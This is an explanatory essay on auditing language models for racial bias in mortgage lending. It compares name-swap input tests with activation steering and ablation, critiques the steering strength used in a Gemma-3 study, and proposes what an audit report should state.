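In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found effects both when they changed the input and when they steered activations. They gave five open language models 197 simulated mortgage applications, each in a Black and a white version, and asked for an interest rate. Mistral 7B's rates averaged 0.14 percentage points higher for the Black versions. The researchers then steered the models' activations to counter the influence of race, which reduced the gaps in loan terms by about a third on average and by up to 70%. The input test showed that the models relied on stated race, and steering showed that the chosen directions could offset part of this effect. Race may also have affected the outputs in ways those directions didn't capture.

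If editing the input has an effect but intervening on the concept inside the model does not, the tester may have changed the wrong part of the model. This could have happened in Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tests, where switching a patient's race changed the scores but ablating the race latents hardly reduced the gap.

Redundancy can also hide a cause, as with the loan model that rejects an applicant because of either race or postcode. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore advises testers to both remove a representation where it is active and inject it where it is inactive. Sometimes a backup pathway becomes active only after the tester disables the main one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation in many later layers, in amounts that varied between components.

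Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation for much of this compensation. In models that classify statements as true or false, they found neurons that always counteract the main signal. Deleting the signal also removes this counteracting effect, so the output changes by less than the signal's own contribution. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 logits to the correct verdict in the unedited model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal, the neuron's contribution rose to +3.9.

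### When only the internal change has an effect

A name can change a representation, and that representation can change the decision, without the name changing the decision. Mueller explains this with the example of a hiker who ducks as a boulder rolls towards them, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

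The simplest reason a positive result can exaggerate a feature's effect is that the tester changed the concept too much. Suppose a loan model approves an application if 2 − 0.1p is positive, where p is the position along a direction that represents race. Changing the applicant's name raises p from 3 to 4, so the score falls from 1.7 to 1.6 and the model still approves. If a tester raises p by 40 instead, the score falls to −2.3 and the model rejects the application, which is a much larger effect than changing the name has.

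The effect of the name may also cancel out. Makelov and colleagues point out that a component could represent a concept along two directions with opposite effects, so changing only one would reveal an effect that the other normally cancels. They doubt that this is common and think a hidden pathway is the more likely explanation.

### A mortgage model that treated names alike

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England report an internal effect without an input effect. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of made-up mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio, but one had a name associated with white people and the other a name associated with Black people. The model had to answer A (approve) or B (deny), and the researchers took the answer with the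 higher logit as its decision.

The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within 22 pairs. It approved only the white-named applicant in 12 of these and only the Black-named applicant in 10 (p = 0.83). A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.7 points in favour of white-associated ones. The difference between the two logits did not depend noticeably on the type of name either. For applications like these, any average preference must be small.

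Tripathy and Buckmann next averaged the difference between the Black-named and white-named activations over all pairs, which gave a vector μ for each layer. They added αμ to the activations to push an application towards the Black-named average, and subtracted αμ to push it towards the white-named average. They tried values of α from 5 to 40.

In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 white-named applicants. Pushing the activations for these applicants towards the Black-named average in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials at α = 40. The other combinations of name, original decision and direction changed few decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses racial information without eliminating it, and that fair outputs can mask "exploitable internal biases".

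### How hard the researchers pushed

Switching the name in an application shifts its activation by μ on average, so α = 1 would reproduce the natural change. Tripathy and Buckmann tested no α between 0 and 5. They report that μ is about 1% as large as a typical activation, so the shift at α = 40 is about 40% as large as the activation itself and may produce an activation that no real application would.

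Ahmad and colleagues place interventions on a scale where +1 is the original input and −1 is its counterpart. They found that the response was nearly linear between these points and levelled off beyond −1. They tested no further than −7. On the same scale, α = 5 corresponds to −9 and α = 40 to −79, both outside the range they tested.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a reference that reveals the excess. The method copies the whole state of a layer, at every position in the text, from one version of the input into the other. If the two versions have the same number of tokens, this is exactly equivalent to replacing the input. In the mortgage study, it would turn 12 of the 409 approvals of white-named applicants (2.9%) into denials. Steering flipped nearly all of the approvals in the sample, so most of those flips came from the strength of the steering, not from the effect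 of changing the name.

A smaller push might have done almost nothing. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering vectors 77 times the size of the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model. The vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention, but only 0.7% and 1.7% when shortened to the natural size. These were language tasks such as translation, so the figures do not carry over to mortgages, but they show that testing only large pushes can be very misleading.

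### The cross-layer test and the placebo

The length of μ grew to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, yet steering in the late layers hardly changed any decisions. To test whether the late difference was meaningful or just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. With the vector from layer 46, α = 10 was enough to flip all 32 approvals. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 also flipped more decisions than layer 24's own vector.

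The late vectors may have worked better simply because they were longer. The researchers compared the vectors at equal values of α and describe no adjustment for length. At α = 10, the vector from layer 46 gives a push of length about 12,000. To match that at α = 40, the vector from layer 24, where the researchers say the difference begins to grow, would need a length of about 300.

The test also inserts the late signal in a place where it never occurs. Changing the signal in the late layers themselves is a more direct test of whether the model uses it, and the model barely responded to that change. The growth of μ also doesn't necessarily mean that the model amplifies race in particular. μ was about 1% of the activation's size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the activations as a whole grew about as much. In the final layer, the length of μ dropped to about 8, which Tripathy and Buckmann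 interpret as a fail-safe. Normalisation, a routine step that rescales activations before the output, could also cause such a drop.

The placebo used difference vectors calculated from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors were much shorter than the race vector and flipped far fewer decisions. Their shortness is evidence that the model distinguishes the two groups of names beyond the differences between individual names. It also weakens the steering comparison, because the placebo interventions were smaller at any given α. A better control would scale the placebo vectors to the length of the race vector.

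Matching the comparison vectors' length to that of the tested vector can change the conclusion. Shih and colleagues found that none of the equal-length comparison vectors had nearly as large an effect as the tested vector in their Llama model, but three of the four had a larger effect in their Qwen model.

The mortgage study includes one comparison using a vector of equal length. Pushing approved Black-named applicants towards the white-named average uses the same vector with the sign reversed, and it caused few denials. So not every push of this size makes Gemma-3 deny an application.

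### The asymmetry, the replications and the missing latents

If moving towards the Black-named average lowers the approval score, moving a denied applicant that way cannot produce an approval, and moving an approved applicant the other way cannot produce a denial. Two of the four combinations of direction and original decision would therefore have no flips even if the effect were perfectly symmetric. This weakens Tripathy and Buckmann's inference of a directional bias from the fact that only one combination flipped many decisions.

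Pushing denied Black-named applicants towards the white-named average produced few approvals, and it is still unclear why. The model denied about 70% of applicants, and many of them may have been too far below the approval threshold for the push to change the decision. Comparing changes in the logits instead of counting flipped decisions would help to settle this.

Qwen2.5 14B and Llama-3.1 8B also approved the two groups at similar rates. In Qwen, however, steering had its largest effect on Black-named applicants, and in later layers. In Llama, steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the sensitive layers, A and B together received less than half of the model's probability, so steering had disrupted its ability to answer in the required format. Checking this total is useful in any study that forces a choice between two answers, because a damaged model will still appear to choose one.

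Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race latents in Gemma-3 with sparse autoencoders at four layers. They ranked the latents by how much their activity differed between the two groups of names after adjusting for the financial details, and the top latents had no recognisable racial meaning. They suggest that information about race is spread over many latents, or that dictionaries of about 16,000 latents were too small. They did not ablate the latents, so this negative result bears only on whether the autoencoders isolate race and leaves open whether the model uses it.

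### Being movable and being moved

The study shows that adding enough of the race vector can make later layers of Gemma-3 turn an approval into a denial. It does not show that the vector has this effect on ordinary applications, and the input test suggests that it hardly ever does. Calling the result a hidden bias assumes that the vector represents the same thing in the model at 40 times its natural size.

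The authors care about the first finding because fairness that depends on suppressing a signal may not be robust. A different prompt, further training or an update might undo the suppression, and an audit of the current outputs would not reveal that risk. They suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such vectors does not systematically change decisions.

This concern is sensible, but the proposed test needs a limit on the size of the push, such as the largest shift that any real change of name produces. Without one, a model could fail merely because it represents race, which it may need to do for legitimate tasks. Researchers could also test the suppression account. If some component suppresses the signal, disabling that component should make an ordinary change of name affect the decision.

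### How far a result carries

A fair result with names can miss a difference that another input test finds. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models that treated names alike, on 8,373 pairs based on real mortgage applications. The versions in each pair differed only in the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its relative income, which the researchers matched to within 10%. In New York, Llama denied 54.7% of the applications when the neighbourhood was mostly Hispanic and 34.0% when it was mostly white.

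Steering had been uninformative in this model, so the internal test did not reveal the gap. However, the two studies differ in more than the signal. Agarwal and colleagues' prompts contained no credit scores, and lenders had denied all of the original applications. The lack of credit scores may have made the model rely more on the neighbourhood.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Llama's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points when Agarwal and colleagues told it to ignore the neighbourhood, but rose to 14.1 when they cast it as a fair-lending examiner. By contrast, Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* quotes the abstract of an audit in which a simple instruction to be unbiased eliminated the approval gap. A remedy that works in one setting therefore needs to be tested again in another.

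Even the direction of an effect can change with the context in the prompt. In Cook and Kazinnik's study, the model Command R charged Black applicants 0.97 percentage points less than white ones when the prompt gave only a credit score and the applicant's race. With a full application, it charged them 0.23 points more. Realistic context also brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety training suppresses stereotypes mainly on tasks that look like bias tests, which is a reason to test a model on the prompts it will receive in use.

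Measuring a different outcome can reveal a different fault. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B denied applications from minority and white neighbourhoods at nearly the same rate. But among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant can hardly contest, for 51.3% of the versions with Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those with white ones.

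The result also depends on which applicants are tested. Suppose a model subtracts 0.5 from the score of every applicant with a Black-associated name and approves scores above zero. If 2% of a lender's applicants score between 0 and 0.5 before the deduction, changing their names to Black-associated ones lowers the approval rate by 2 percentage points. At another lender using the same model, where 20% of applicants score in that range, the same change lowers the rate by 20 points. An auditor should therefore test applications like those the lender receives.

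### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge how far a result carries only if the auditor reports the conditions of the test:

- the model version, the full prompt, and where the test inputs came from
- the concept, every way in which the test signalled it, and the standard that makes it undesirable
- how many edited pairs the auditor discarded, and why
- the flips in each direction, the change in scores, and the same figures for placebo edits
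- a confidence interval for the effect, and the largest effect that the auditor would consider harmless
- for internal changes, the layer, the method of finding the direction, and the size of the push relative to the natural shift
- the results at natural size, the results for control vectors of equal length, and any damage to other abilities
- the proxies that the auditor tested and those that remain untested

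Tanyel and Ayvaz would also measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. If copying the whole state has no effect but intervening on a learned direction does, they advise against treating the direction's effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

A report in this form on the mortgage study would state that changing the name altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, with no detectable preference for either group. It would limit this finding to Gemma-3 12B, the 30 names and the synthetic applications tested. It would present the steering result separately, as a response to pushes at least five times the average shift, and note that a natural-sized push was not tested.
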